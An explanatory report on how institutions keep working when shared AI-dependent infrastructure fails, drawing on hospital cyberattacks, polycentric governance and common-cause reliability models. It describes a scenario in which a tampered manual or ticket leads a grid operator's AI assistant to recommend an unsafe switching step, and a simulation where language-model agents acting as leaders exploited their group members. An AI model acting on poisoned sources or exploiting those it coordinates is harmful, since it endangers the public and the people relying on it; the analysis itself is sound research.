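# Which institutions keep working when AI-dependent infrastructure fails at scale

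## What counts as an institution that keeps working

Electricity, payments, transport, health care and communications run on software that many organizations share, and increasingly on artificial intelligence (AI) models. One fault in a shared part can therefore stop many services on the same day. Researchers in fields from disaster sociology to reliability engineering have tried to explain why only some organizations keep serving people through such a failure. Most of their evidence comes from failures that did not involve AI, such as hurricanes, blackouts and the collapse of states.

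A single hospital system shows the problem on a small scale. Early on February 19, 2026, leaders of the University of Mississippi Medical Center (UMMC) learned of a cyberattack and shut down the network to contain it. The electronic records system also went down, cutting off patient histories, test results, appointment booking and billing (Siegler, 2026, *Cyberattack causes UMMC to close clinics, cancel appointments for second day*). Staff lost Wi-Fi and phone lines as well (Dilworth, 2026, *Months after UMMC cyberattack, questions persist about patient data and systems improvements*). UMMC (2026) describes nurses and doctors pushing aside their computers on wheels and working with binders and paper. The medical center closed its clinics across the state and canceled nearly all elective procedures. It kept treating patients in its emergency departments, its wards and Mississippi's only Level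 1 trauma center, which handles the worst injuries.

A single incident can stop a hospital's records, billing and messaging at once because these systems are connected. According to ASPR TRACIE, the US health department's information service for medical emergency planners, the records system almost always links to notification, laboratory, radiology, pharmacy, ordering and billing systems. Such incidents are common. The FBI received 460 ransomware reports about health care organizations in 2025, up from 238 in 2024.

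Did the medical center keep working? The answer depends on whether one means the organization, its rules or the care that patients received.

### Institutions, organizations and essential functions

An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles through which people get something done. An organization is a body, such as a hospital or a utility, that acts within such rules. The economist Douglass North, in *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, compared institutions to the rules of a game and organizations to its players. Hodgson (2019), in *Prospects for institutional research*, counts organizations as institutions too, since a bank or a university is itself a system of rules, including rules about who belongs to it and who is in charge. He adds that North, in correspondence, denied having meant to exclude them. The distinction is useful for studying breakdowns on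 either view, because the rules and the body can fail separately. The rules of hospital care, such as who may order a drug and who must check the dose, can run on paper as well as on a screen, so a hospital that lost its computers but kept its rules would be better off than one with perfect computers and no agreed rules.

An essential function is a service that people cannot long do without, such as water, emergency care, payments or emergency calls. Whether it continues is a separate question from whether the organization that normally provides it survives. US policy has moved toward this distinction. A 2001 law, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, defined critical infrastructure as vital "systems and assets". The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later drew up a list of functions instead, and its *National Critical Functions*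 (2019) explains that earlier programs had concentrated on assets and organizations.

On November 9, 2026, Ridgecrest Regional Hospital in California took its systems offline after a cyber incident. The same day, an internet outage at the hospital system's pharmacy halted new prescriptions and refills, according to DysruptionHub's *Ridgecrest Regional Hospital in California takes systems offline after cyber incident* (2026). Electronic payment stopped, but customers whose medicines were ready could perhaps still collect them by paying cash. The function of payment survived without its usual provider. Hodgson counts money as an institution because people share rules about its value and exchange, and those rules need no internet connection. Payment survived only in part, though, because cash helped only customers who had it with them and whose prescriptions staff had already filled.

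### Three ways to fail together

In a cascading failure, a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it. Siegler reported that Mississippi's county health departments used the medical center's records system for their own clinics, so their staff had to switch to paper too. The departments' services stayed open, which means the cascade stopped at their records.

In a common-cause failure, several components fail from one shared cause, even if none depends on another. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers worldwide. Airlines that did not depend on one another lost their computers at the same time, but they recovered at different speeds. Noam points out in *Into the next generation of digital protection* that Delta suffered more than its competitors and grounded flights for five days.

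Correlated failure is the broadest of these terms. It means failures that occur together more often than independent chance would produce, whatever the reason. Suppose two hospitals buy the same model for spotting patients who are about to deteriorate. Both could overlook the same sort of patient on the same night, even with every computer running normally. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say more generally that institutions relying on shared models or decision pipelines may have correlated failures. A run of failures does not prove correlation, though. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US aviation regulator all had outages within a week in November 2026, but that the companies and the government said they had no evidence of a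 link.

AI adds two complications. *SoK*, a review of AI security in infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), argues that common models and synchronized automation create paths for failure that a map of pipes and cables would not show. The dependence can also be circular. *Load-Bearing*, a resilience agenda from the Carnegie Endowment (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), observes that grid operators are coming to need AI, while AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) likewise warns that trouble at data centers could cause cascading failures in other critical systems.

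### When an institution has "held up"

Whether an institution kept working during a failure depends on the answers to five questions. For the Mississippi case, the answers are mixed, based on accounts from Siegler, Dilworth and UMMC itself.

| Test | Question | Mississippi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which function | Which service continued, and at what standard? | Emergency, trauma and inpatient care, and dialysis; most clinic visits and elective surgery stopped |
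| How soon | How long did people wait before service resumed? | Hospital care went over to paper the same day; urgent clinic patients waited up to about a week |
| For how long | How long did the substitute last, or need to last? | Nine days |
| For whom | Who got the service and who did not? | Inpatients and emergencies did; people with routine appointments mostly did not |
| With what outside help | Who else carried part of the load? | Outside specialists helped with the response, and the FBI with the investigation |

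British bank supervisors already ask for something similar. Banks must set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) defines as the maximum tolerable disruption, measured by a length of time and any other relevant metrics. The PRA's *Impact tolerances* adds that the limit should apply at peak times as well as on ordinary days. Time alone can mislead, because an hour's outage that hits every pensioner on payment day differs from an hour's outage at night. The ACT Wiki's *Impact tolerance*, a reference page for corporate treasurers, reproduces a regulators' text that suggests also counting the customers or transactions affected.

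Duration should be assessed separately because a manual fallback, meaning work by hand or with simpler tools after the automated system stops, can become unsustainable over time. Nine days was a fast recovery for such an attack. The University of Vermont Medical Center went without its electronic records for 28 days in 2020, at a cost of about $65 million. *Nurse leaders discuss lessons learned from cyberattack*, from the US association of nurse leaders (AONL), describes how a hospital system in Lubbock, Texas, worked without electronic records for nearly two months in 2024. Even in Mississippi, revenue for the month fell about 20% below budget, partly because staff had not yet entered charges logged on paper into the computers. An organization with small reserves might run out of money even if it treats patients well using paper records.

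The standard of service is the hardest thing to judge from outside. UMMC's leader called its care during the attack safe, but in a letter thanking staff, written after eight days. Dilworth cites 2026 University of Minnesota research on Medicare patients, who are mostly older Americans. Among those in hospital during a ransomware attack, death rates were on average 34% to 38% higher than among patients discharged in the five weeks before. Such comparisons have to account for hospitals cancelling routine surgery, which leaves them with sicker patients. Still, a rise of that size is a strong reason not to assume that an institution maintained its standard of service just because it stayed open.

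Outside help matters most when the failure is large. The Mississippi attack struck one organization, and bedside monitors for critical patients kept running, according to Muhammad in *State's medical community ponders how to move forward after UMMC ransomware attack*. Other hospitals could in principle take patients, although the web page showing which services were diverting them was down. If a common cause disabled systems across a whole region, neighboring hospitals would be working on paper too. An organization that kept working by relying on its neighbors has shown little about how it would do in that case.

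### The trouble with learning from survivors

Survivor bias, the error of drawing lessons only from the cases that survived, is a constant danger in this field. Organizations that survive a disaster tend to write up what they did, while those that closed have fewer people left to write anything. UMMC's leader credited its security measures and backup procedures, and the nurse leaders in Lubbock credited teamwork, a resilient workforce and commitment to care. Both may be right, but hospitals that did badly may have had the same strengths.

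We can't tell whether a preparation helped by looking only at the institutions that kept working. In an invented example, 20 hospitals lose their records and ten stay open. All ten had paper binders ready, which would suggest that binders helped if we didn't know that nine of the ten that closed had them too. Of the 19 hospitals with binders, ten stayed open, or 53%, compared with 50% of all 20, so the binders made hardly any visible difference.

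A related mistake is to credit an institution with resilience when it was lucky in how little the shock damaged. UMMC officials believed that the attackers had reached only the local servers, not the copies in the cloud. A hospital with the same staff and plans might have done far worse if it had lost both. The best protection against such mistakes is to compare organizations that failed with organizations that coped under the same shock, and to count the people who went without service even where the organization survived.

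### What AI does in infrastructure now

Infrastructure is AI-dependent when it cannot operate normally without the output of AI models, or of shared software that people use AI models to build, run or repair. This broad definition covers situations with quite different consequences.

When a model predicts or recommends and a person decides, losing the model leaves that person with less information. Some AI output changes a network route or a switch setting without anyone's approval, and losing that AI can stop the service unless something else takes over. Ordinary software that contains no model, but that programmers wrote or repaired with AI, can fail while every AI service is running normally. In October 2026, for example, AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind websites around the world. Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that the urgent patching led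 to some limited outages.

An AI assistant's advice can turn into action without any change in the software. Thapa and colleagues imagine a grid operator with an AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices. Someone tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching step. The human operator, who is formally in control, accepts the recommendation because they are tired, short of time and used to good advice.

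The firmest numbers are for hospitals. The US health department's technology policy office, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals used predictive AI in or through their records systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The most common use, predicting risks for inpatients, is advisory. Administrative uses grew faster. Use for billing rose 25 percentage points in one year and use for scheduling rose 16, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* Generative AI, the kind that produces text, was in the records systems of 31.5% of hospitals in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

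Which hospitals use AI, and who supplies it, may matter more than how many use it. About 80% of hospitals used models from the company that supplied their records system. Among customers of the largest supplier, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals with other systems. The figure was 86% for hospitals that belonged to a larger group and 37% for independent ones. So the AI tends to run inside the records system, which is the system that went offline in Mississippi, and many hospitals get both from one company. This creates a risk of common-cause failure, to which small independent hospitals are less exposed even though they usually have less money.

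The documents are vaguer about the other sectors. Noam writes that AI systems already control entire telecommunications networks, and that others manage energy, transport and financial services. Pendleton and colleagues describe AI in December 2026 as becoming essential to running the grid and keeping transport safe. They note that a model failure at a bank may give a customer a needless fraud alert, while a failed AI control system at a utility could cut off power or water. Much of what people write about the grid concerns the future. The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking AI's Grid Modernization Potential* proposes AI for forecasting demand, planning maintenance and, more ambitiously, isolating faults without human help. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, likewise stresses what new tools will enable operators to do, and neither report measures present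 use.

The hospital figures date from 2024, which is old for this technology, and they show how many hospitals use AI but not how many could manage if it stopped. Counts also miss what Thapa and colleagues call "shadow AI", tools that staff use without approval or documentation, for instance to troubleshoot equipment or write code. Managers may not know about this use. According to Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, five separately prepared sector reviews all found that AI adoption was ahead of governance, even at the most capable organizations. It is even harder to establish how much infrastructure software AI has written or repaired, because the finished program may carry no trace of it.

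Because so much about present dependence is uncertain, evidence on which institutions keep working has to come from several kinds of sources. Theories of governance and redundancy predict which arrangements will fail and why. Field researchers have followed organizations through disasters, and case studies of hurricanes, blackouts and collapsed states compare the organizations that coped and those that did not. Statistical studies cover many communities, and experiments test how people take over when automation stops. The software and AI outages of 2024 to 2026 are most like a failure of AI-dependent infrastructure, though most of them lasted hours or days.

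## Polycentric governance and what it predicts about failure

One theory about which institutions keep working grew out of a dispute over how to govern American cities. In the mid-twentieth century, many reformers thought that US metropolitan areas had too many overlapping cities, counties and special districts, and wanted to merge them into one government for each area. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) disagreed. They wrote that critics called the existing arrangement "organized chaos" and wanted a single dominant center, sometimes called "Gargantua". They proposed that the overlapping governments might instead form an orderly system, which they called polycentric.

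In polycentric governance, several decision-making centers act with real autonomy under some shared rules and take account of one another, whereas in monocentric governance one center holds final authority. The political scientist Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, traced the word to Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher. Polanyi contrasted work directed through a chain of command with work by independent people who adjust to one another within general rules. Science was a favorite example of his, since researchers choose their own problems and respond to one another's results without anyone directing them all.

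Ostrom and his coauthors argued that the efficiency of a polycentric system depends on three conditions. The unit of government has to match the area that a service affects, so a park and a river basin need units of different sizes. Units have to cooperate on work that benefits them all, and some other body, such as a court, has to be able to settle their disputes. Ostrom conceded that the 1961 article had seriously neglected the general rules under which the units act. Without such rules, two cities could give conflicting orders about a shared bridge, and neither would have to give way.

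*Polycentricity* (Aligica and Tarko, 2012) compares cases such as science, markets, common law and city government, and identifies three conditions necessary for a polycentric system. First, the centers must put different ideas into practice, not just propose them, so a system whose centers all do the same thing is not polycentric even if they are legally independent. Second, the centers must make operational decisions without the level above. Third, the people under the shared rules must find them useful and be able to see roughly what follows from them. If a condition fails, the system may become monocentric or turn into violent disorder.

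### The police studies

Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and colleague at Indiana University, tested the argument in the 1970s through a series of comparisons of police departments, where small and large ones often work side by side. *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) summarizes the results.

In Indianapolis, the researchers picked three small independent cities with 12,000 to 16,000 residents and 18 to 25 police officers each. They compared each city with an adjacent neighborhood that had similar housing and residents, all white and middle-class, but was policed by the Indianapolis force of more than 1,100 officers. Surveys found that residents of the small cities had suffered less crime and received more help, faster responses and more follow-up. The large force did better on none of the measures, but it may have been cheaper.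 The small cities spent $12.76 per resident on police, while the researchers estimated that Indianapolis spent about $10.72 per resident in the matched neighborhoods.

Colleagues found the same pattern in Grand Rapids and Nashville. Ostrom and Whitaker's *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness* compared the small police departments of two poor Black villages with Chicago's force in three similar neighborhoods. Chicago spent about 14 times as much per resident, yet its residents in those neighborhoods were no more likely to report good experiences.

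A 1972 study of the St. Louis area covered 44 neighborhoods and a wider range of departments. The table, based on figures from Whitaker and colleagues, gives the share of neighborhoods in each group that did better than the study-wide average.

| Full-time officers in the department | Neighborhoods | Fewer crime victims | More residents helped by police | More residents who said police respond very rapidly | More residents who rated police outstanding |
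|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 9 | 78% | 33% | 33% | 44% |
| 11 to 76 | 24 | 42% | 67% | 79% | 67% |
| 436 or 2,200 | 11 | 45% | 36% | 9% | 9% |

Medium-sized departments did best on three of these four measures, so the results do not favor the smallest possible unit. The researchers suspected that smaller departments did well because they put more of their officers on patrol, where officers got to know the area, and because they lost less information by passing it through fewer layers of management. They had not yet tested either explanation.

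These studies measured residents' experiences and opinions of neighborhood policing on ordinary days. They did not test how departments coped with a flood or a failed radio network. The evidence on the number of departments was also more mixed than the evidence on their size. Elinor Ostrom and Parks reanalyzed a national survey and found some support for the reformers' claim that a metropolitan area with fewer departments can get the same service for less money.

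### Nested units

Elinor Ostrom later turned to fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users managed themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared arrangements that had lasted, some for centuries, with others that had failed, and identified eight design principles. The lasting arrangements had clear boundaries and rules that fitted local conditions. Users could help change the rules, monitors answered to the users, penalties started small, people had cheap ways to settle disputes, and outside governments let users organize. The eighth principle concerns larger systems, which people ran through smaller units nested within larger ones. For instance, farmers on one branch canal might share out their own water, while a body for the whole network divided it among the branches.

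Nesting could help in a breakdown because different levels can handle problems of different sizes. The farmers can repair a gate on their own branch, but they need the larger body to manage the reservoir. If the larger body stops working, each branch can still share out whatever water arrives. But these principles came mostly from communities whose members could watch one another's fields and boats. *Design for Dynamic Fitness* (Garcia, Deslatte and colleagues, 2026), a study of city water utilities, cautions that even broad design principles apply only under certain conditions of the system and its surroundings.

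### What the theory predicts in a breakdown

Suppose ten neighboring cities each have their own government and water utility, all under the law of one state. The software that controls the pumps fails in one city.

The theory predicts that people with local knowledge will use it. A pump operator may know which valves still turn by hand and which hospital has the smallest tank. If the city has its own authority, its staff can act on this knowledge at once, much as Coast Guard crews did in Hurricane Katrina. Polanyi argued for independent decisions on the same grounds, that whoever is most competent to take each step should take it. Local staff need both the authority and the knowledge. A utility that has let software run its pumps for ten years may still have the authority but no longer have anyone who knows the valves.

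If ten cities each run their own water utility, a mistake by one city's managers, such as draining the wrong reservoir, cuts off water only to that city's residents. The same mistake by a regional utility could leave all ten cities without water. *A Polycentric Approach for Addressing Wicked Social Problems* (2025), a paper in the Ostrom tradition, adds that people can notice small failures earlier and fix them faster. The theory therefore predicts smaller failures, but not fewer, because each of the ten utilities can make mistakes. Failures stay local only if the utilities share no part that can fail in all of them and no connection through which a failure can spread. Even a small chance of a shared fault can cancel much of the benefit of having separate utilities.

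In a wider outage, cities may try different responses. One might truck in water, another might borrow generators, and a third might tell people to boil tap water. The rest can then copy whatever works. This requires that cities make different choices, that they hear about each other's results, and that the outage lasts long enough for them to use what they learn. Lessons from a six-hour outage can help only in the next one.

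Garcia and colleagues found some support for this in 35 years of records on 16 US urban water utilities. The institutions that could cope with more complex water systems had invested in both a variety of possible responses and their capacity to process information. In their framework, full decentralization allows many responses but limits the flow of information between utilities, which then duplicate one another's work. Their evidence concerns adaptation over years, so it is only indirectly relevant to a sudden software failure.

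The last prediction is that neighbors will help. A city that still has water can send some to a city that has none, without waiting for a national plan. *A Polycentric Approach* gives the example of interstate compacts, agreements through which US states act together without the federal government. But a city will have no water to spare if the same fault has hit its own pumps. Help will come faster if the cities have compatible equipment and have already agreed who pays.

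### The theory applied to disaster relief

In *Polycentricity in Disaster Relief*, Coyne and Lemke (2011) applied the theory to emergencies. They started from a book on recovery after Hurricane Katrina that compared help from the federal government, local governments, private organizations and individuals. They call relief polycentric when such groups and individuals can each make their own decisions under a shared rule of law.

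Coyne and Lemke also challenged a standard economic argument for government relief, which is that relief is a public good. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. They drew on the economist William Shughart, who pointed out that rescue teams, drinking water and medical supplies are scarce and that suppliers can easily withhold them. The same was true of the trailers that housed people after Katrina.

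If the economic argument for decentralized relief is right, firms, churches and charities can supply much of what people need, and relief can continue when a federal agency fails. But this relief could arrive quickly and still miss many people. A store that has reopened serves people who can pay, and a congregation may look after its own members first. A public agency may be the only body with a duty to reach the people they miss. Statistics from many communities are needed to determine how often decentralized relief does better overall, because the economic argument alone can't show this.

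### Objections and replies

Critics since the metropolitan reformers have complained of duplicated effort, such as ten cities paying for ten control rooms. Vincent Ostrom replied that overlapping agencies often provide different services, as the FBI and local police do. *A Polycentric Approach for Addressing Wicked Social Problems* treats redundancy itself as an advantage, but also lists higher coordination costs and more conflict as drawbacks of having more centers. A second control room is useful when the first one fails, but if all ten are likely to fail together, residents pay for ten and get little more protection than one would provide.

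Governments that share a duty can also shift blame, each waiting for another to act and accusing it afterward. Shared responsibility can distort incentives in less obvious ways too. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) reviews Elinor Ostrom's research on policing and the community policing programs that later spread across the country. It finds the programs generally ineffective and attributes this to strategic interplay between federal, state and local law enforcement. Defenders of polycentric systems can reply that a single central authority can hide its mistakes too, and that voters in one of ten cities can at least compare their city with the other nine. That comparison is fair only if the governments agreed beforehand who had to do what.

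Small units may also lack money and skill. Ostrom and Whitaker quote Sherry Arnstein's summary of common arguments against community control, including that it can give poor people power without the funds to succeed. Residents of the two Chicago villages reported treatment about as good on a fraction of the budget, which partly answers this objection. However, police patrol depends heavily on knowing the neighborhood, whereas repairing a hacked control system takes specialists whom few small cities employ. Vincent Ostrom's condition about scale suggests a better reply, which is to have the city operate the valves and a statewide team provide the specialists.

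Hidden power is harder to deal with. A state that controls a city's budget, or a company that supplies its software, may in practice decide matters that formally belong to the council. Vincent Ostrom saw part of this problem when he wrote that dispersed formal authority is not enough, and that a system can be polycentric only so long as no single set of decision makers dominates all its structures. A defender can therefore say that a city dominated by its supplier was never part of a polycentric system. This defense risks making the theory impossible to test, because supporters could use it to explain away any failure.

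Some tasks do need one coordinator. Generators on the same power grid have to stay in step from one second to the next, and two air traffic controllers cannot both direct the same plane. Vincent Ostrom accepted that a mostly polycentric system may have monocentric parts. *The structure of effective governance of disaster response networks* used the views of 25 elite US incident commanders, who lead the response to complex disasters, to model an ideal network. The model combined a moderately tight core with a looser periphery, and was neither rigidly centralized nor highly integrated. This is expert opinion about what works, and confirming it would require comparing real responses.

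### When independent centers use the same model

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) separates structural polycentricity from behavioral diversity, which Aligica and Tarko's definition combines. A system is structurally polycentric if authority is dispersed across several centers, and behaviorally diverse if those centers make different decisions in comparable situations. A system can be structurally polycentric without being behaviorally diverse.

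Their paper starts with a mathematical model of when authority has to be dispersed. Agents can stay independent or join a group whose leader decides for them. A group of m members splits a fixed cost κ, so each member's share is κ/m, and everyone except the leader also bears a loss ℓ from giving up control. Joining is worthwhile if the saving, κ − κ/m, is at least ℓ, which sets a minimum size for the group.

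The maximum size comes from the leader's temptation to exploit members. Exploiting one member earns the leader d in each of the L rounds before that member can leave. If the member then leaves, the leader's share of the fixed cost rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1), an increase of κ/(m(m − 1)) in every later round. Let δ be the chance that the game continues after each round, and α the chance that an exploited member leaves for good. The leader gains nothing from exploitation when

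α × δ^L × κ/(m(m − 1)) ≥ d × (1 − δ^L)

The left side shrinks quickly as the group grows, because a leader with many members loses little when one leaves. The simulations use κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, d = 0.4, δ = 0.99, L = 5 and α = 1. With these values, a group needs at least three members to be worth joining and can have at most seven before the threat of leaving stops working. If 30 agents all want to be in accountable groups, they need at least five groups, since four groups of seven hold only 28. The theorem shows which arrangements are possible but does not establish that agents will settle on one of them.

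The researchers ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents that used the language model GPT-6 Luna. Half the simulations began with one leader over all the agents, and half began with every agent independent. Two or more groups of three to seven members coexisted in 117 of the 200 periods, but they did not last. Leaders exploited members, members left, and new groups formed. Leaders captured 92% of the gains from cooperation when the agents had started out independent. They captured 104% when the agents had started under one leader, so the other members together did worse than if they had stayed alone. Leaders captured so much partly because they could often replace the members they lost, which made the threat of leaving weaker than in the theory.

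The researchers then gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the same decisions that Luna had faced. Sol chose new exploitation in 42% of 1,988 cases and Luna in 32%, and the two models agreed in 66%. If they had decided independently at those rates, they would have agreed in about 53%. Some extra agreement is unsurprising because both models saw the same circumstances, but shared circumstances can also lead separate centers to act alike. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did not test whether centers that run the same model make correlated decisions. They only raise the possibility, citing earlier research in which language models often repeated themselves and gave similar answers to one another on open-ended questions.

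Suppose the ten cities in the earlier example all buy the same model to advise them on water pressure. Each council chose it freely, has its own contract and may overrule it. But the model has a flaw that makes it classify a real drop in reservoir levels as a sensor fault during a rare kind of cold snap. When that weather comes, it advises all ten utilities to wait, and all ten managers do, although each has full legal power to act. The region is still polycentric by Vincent Ostrom's test of formal independence, but it fails Aligica and Tarko's first condition because the cities have stopped putting different ideas into practice.

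None of the theory's four predictions can then be relied on. The pump operator's knowledge matters only if someone enters it into the system or overrules the advice. The error reaches all ten cities, even though they are governed independently and no pipe connects them. Their utilities are all running the same experiment, so they can't compare different approaches. By the time the pressure falls, none of the neighbors has water to spare. The unelected supplier can change the advice in all ten cities with one update.

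Outside checks might not catch the error either. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that under a hypothetical superintelligent authority, safeguards that normally work independently would weaken together, because they all depend on the same capacity for oversight. Something similar could happen on a small scale if the council, the auditor and the state regulator all asked the same model whether the advice was sound.

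Cities that use the same model can still make different decisions if they feed it different data, set different thresholds for caution or employ staff who often disagree with it. A single regional utility could even be more diverse in practice than the ten cities if it ran two unlike models and kept a paper procedure beside them. The comparison of Luna and Sol suggests how a state could test this. It could give all ten cities the same simulated emergencies, have them respond with their own staff and settings, and count how often they make the same choice, especially when that choice is wrong.

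## Why backups fail together

Reliability engineers studied the problem of the ten cities long before cities could buy advice from AI models. A nuclear plant may have three emergency generators so that it can lose two without harm. But if all three burn fuel from the same tank, water in that tank can stop them all. Engineers therefore ask how much of each generator's risk of failure comes from causes it shares with the other two.

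### The beta-factor model

Let p be the chance that a component fails when someone needs it. In the 1970s the engineer Karl Fleming split p into two parts. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that disable every copy at once, and the remaining 1 − β comes from faults that strike each copy separately. With n copies, the chance that all of them fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

The first term is the chance of the shared cause, and the second is the chance that n separate faults coincide.

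Suppose three generators each have a 1% chance of failing to start, so p = 0.01 and n = 3. If they share no cause of failure, β is 0 and the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If β is 0.1, the first term is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand, and the second is too small to matter. A failure of all three is then about a thousand times more likely, although each generator is as reliable as before.

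The table gives the number of times that all copies would fail in a million emergencies.

| Copies | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 590 | 1,081 |
| 3 | 1 | 500.9 | 1,000.7 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 500.0 | 1,000.0 |

With β at 0.1, a second generator removes almost nine-tenths of the risk, so it is well worth buying. A fourth removes less than a thousandth of the risk that remains with three. Halving β, for instance by removing half of the shared causes, nearly halves the risk.

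*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) says that Fleming's β is still the default way to represent common causes in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. The paper gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher ones where components share their surroundings, design or maintenance. Even at 1%, three generators would all fail about 101 times in a million emergencies, compared with once if their failures were independent.

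US nuclear regulators use a database of past failures to estimate β, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its backups. Engineers have far fewer such records for software, and the usual range for β may be much too low for it. Three copies of one program will all make the same mistake when they get the same input, so β is close to 1 for a programming error.

Fleming's model also assumes that a shared cause disables either every copy or none. Lagos and Ávila compared it with five models that drop this assumption, after adjusting all six so that any two components shared the same fraction of their failures. With that fraction at 20% in a network of 30 components, the first failure took down an average of 1.24 components in Fleming's model and 6.0 in one where each shock hits only some components. Fleming's model produces mostly single failures and occasionally the loss of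 all 30, while the other produces frequent medium-sized failures and almost never a total one. So researchers who know only how often two AI models make the same mistake can't work out how often 30 would.

### Ten cities in a storm

In this example, each of the ten cities has a 5% chance of losing its water control system in a severe storm, whether they run ten independent systems or share one.

| | Ten independent systems | One shared system |
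|---|---|---|
| Average number of cities that lose control | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one city does | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten do | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |
| Chance that a city in trouble has no working neighbor | About 1 in 500 billion | 100% |

The advantage of independent systems is that neighbors can help a city in trouble. A budget officer who looked only at averages would see no difference between independent and shared systems. The shared system might even seem better, since it causes trouble in one storm out of 20, while with independent systems at least one city is in trouble in two storms out of five.

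Real regions lie somewhere in between. If a tenth of each city's risk comes from a shared cause, then when one city loses its system, there is about a 10% chance that all nine neighbors have lost theirs too. For mutual aid, β is roughly the share of local failures in which nobody nearby can help.

Sharing may also make the system better, because ten cities together can afford specialists that one can't. If the shared system fails in only 1% of storms, the average number of cities with a failed system falls from 0.5 to 0.1 per storm, but all ten fail at once and can't help each other. The shared system still does less damage on average unless a failure without help is more than five times as bad as a failure with help. It probably isn't that much worse for a two-hour outage, but it could easily be for a week without water.

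### The case for duplication

Public administrators long regarded two agencies doing one job as waste. The political scientist Martin Landau challenged this view in 1969 in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He opened with a flight on which something went wrong with the rudder. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, and later told Landau that the danger had been smaller than it seemed. Landau concluded that an airliner is "a very redundant system" and that this makes it both reliable and adaptable.

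Landau's argument for redundancy in government multiplies failure probabilities, as in the β = 0 column above. Jonathan Bendor's book *Parallel Systems*, quoted on fs.blog, applies the same calculation to car brakes. Landau knew that it works only if the parts fail independently. He said less about how agencies could meet that condition when they hire from the same schools, obey the same law and read the same reports.

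Landau also had an argument for redundancy that doesn't depend on multiplication. When nobody knows which policy is best, a government can try several at once and compare them. This kind of redundancy is useful only if the parts differ. Landau warned that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors (reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). The blog applies this to the F-35 fighter, a single program that left the Pentagon with no alternative to compare it with.

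Landau took a sharper line in later work with Chisholm, calling efficiency the most pernicious doctrine in public administration in *The Arrogance of Optimism*. In *Redundancy and Diversity*, Low, Ostrom, Simon and Wilson (2003) compared engineered, biological and social systems. They similarly argued that overlap which looks wasteful can protect fisheries and other natural resources from their managers' mistakes. Their title separates redundancy from diversity, which Landau tended not to distinguish. A city can guard against a worn bearing with a spare pump of the same make, but it needs a pump of a different design to guard against a design flaw.

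### When backups cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that backups could make certain systems safe. *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his study of the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They then cut back the emergency water that would have protected the reactor core.

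Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next before anyone has time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture can wait until next week, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow called accidents "normal" in systems with both properties, meaning that they are inevitable in the long run, even if rare. Extra safety devices can make accidents more likely because they add parts that interact.

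He also saw a dilemma about authority. People at the scene of a complex failure need freedom to work out what is happening, but a tightly coupled system needs everyone to carry out a prepared plan at once. This is as much a problem for polycentric theory, which relies on local discretion, as it is for rival theories.

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called high-reliability organizations, which seemed to escape the dilemma. Their cases included US air traffic control, a large electric utility and navy aircraft carriers, all of which did dangerous work every day with few serious accidents. The carriers were centralized in routine matters, with decisions made by rank, but they decentralized when many planes were landing, and authority moved to whoever knew most. Several people watched each landing, and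 even the most junior sailor on deck could stop it.

These studies have the survivor problem described earlier, because the researchers chose organizations with good records. Carrier crews also practice constantly and have generous budgets. A water utility might have to take over from a failed AI controller once in ten years, with whoever is on the night shift.

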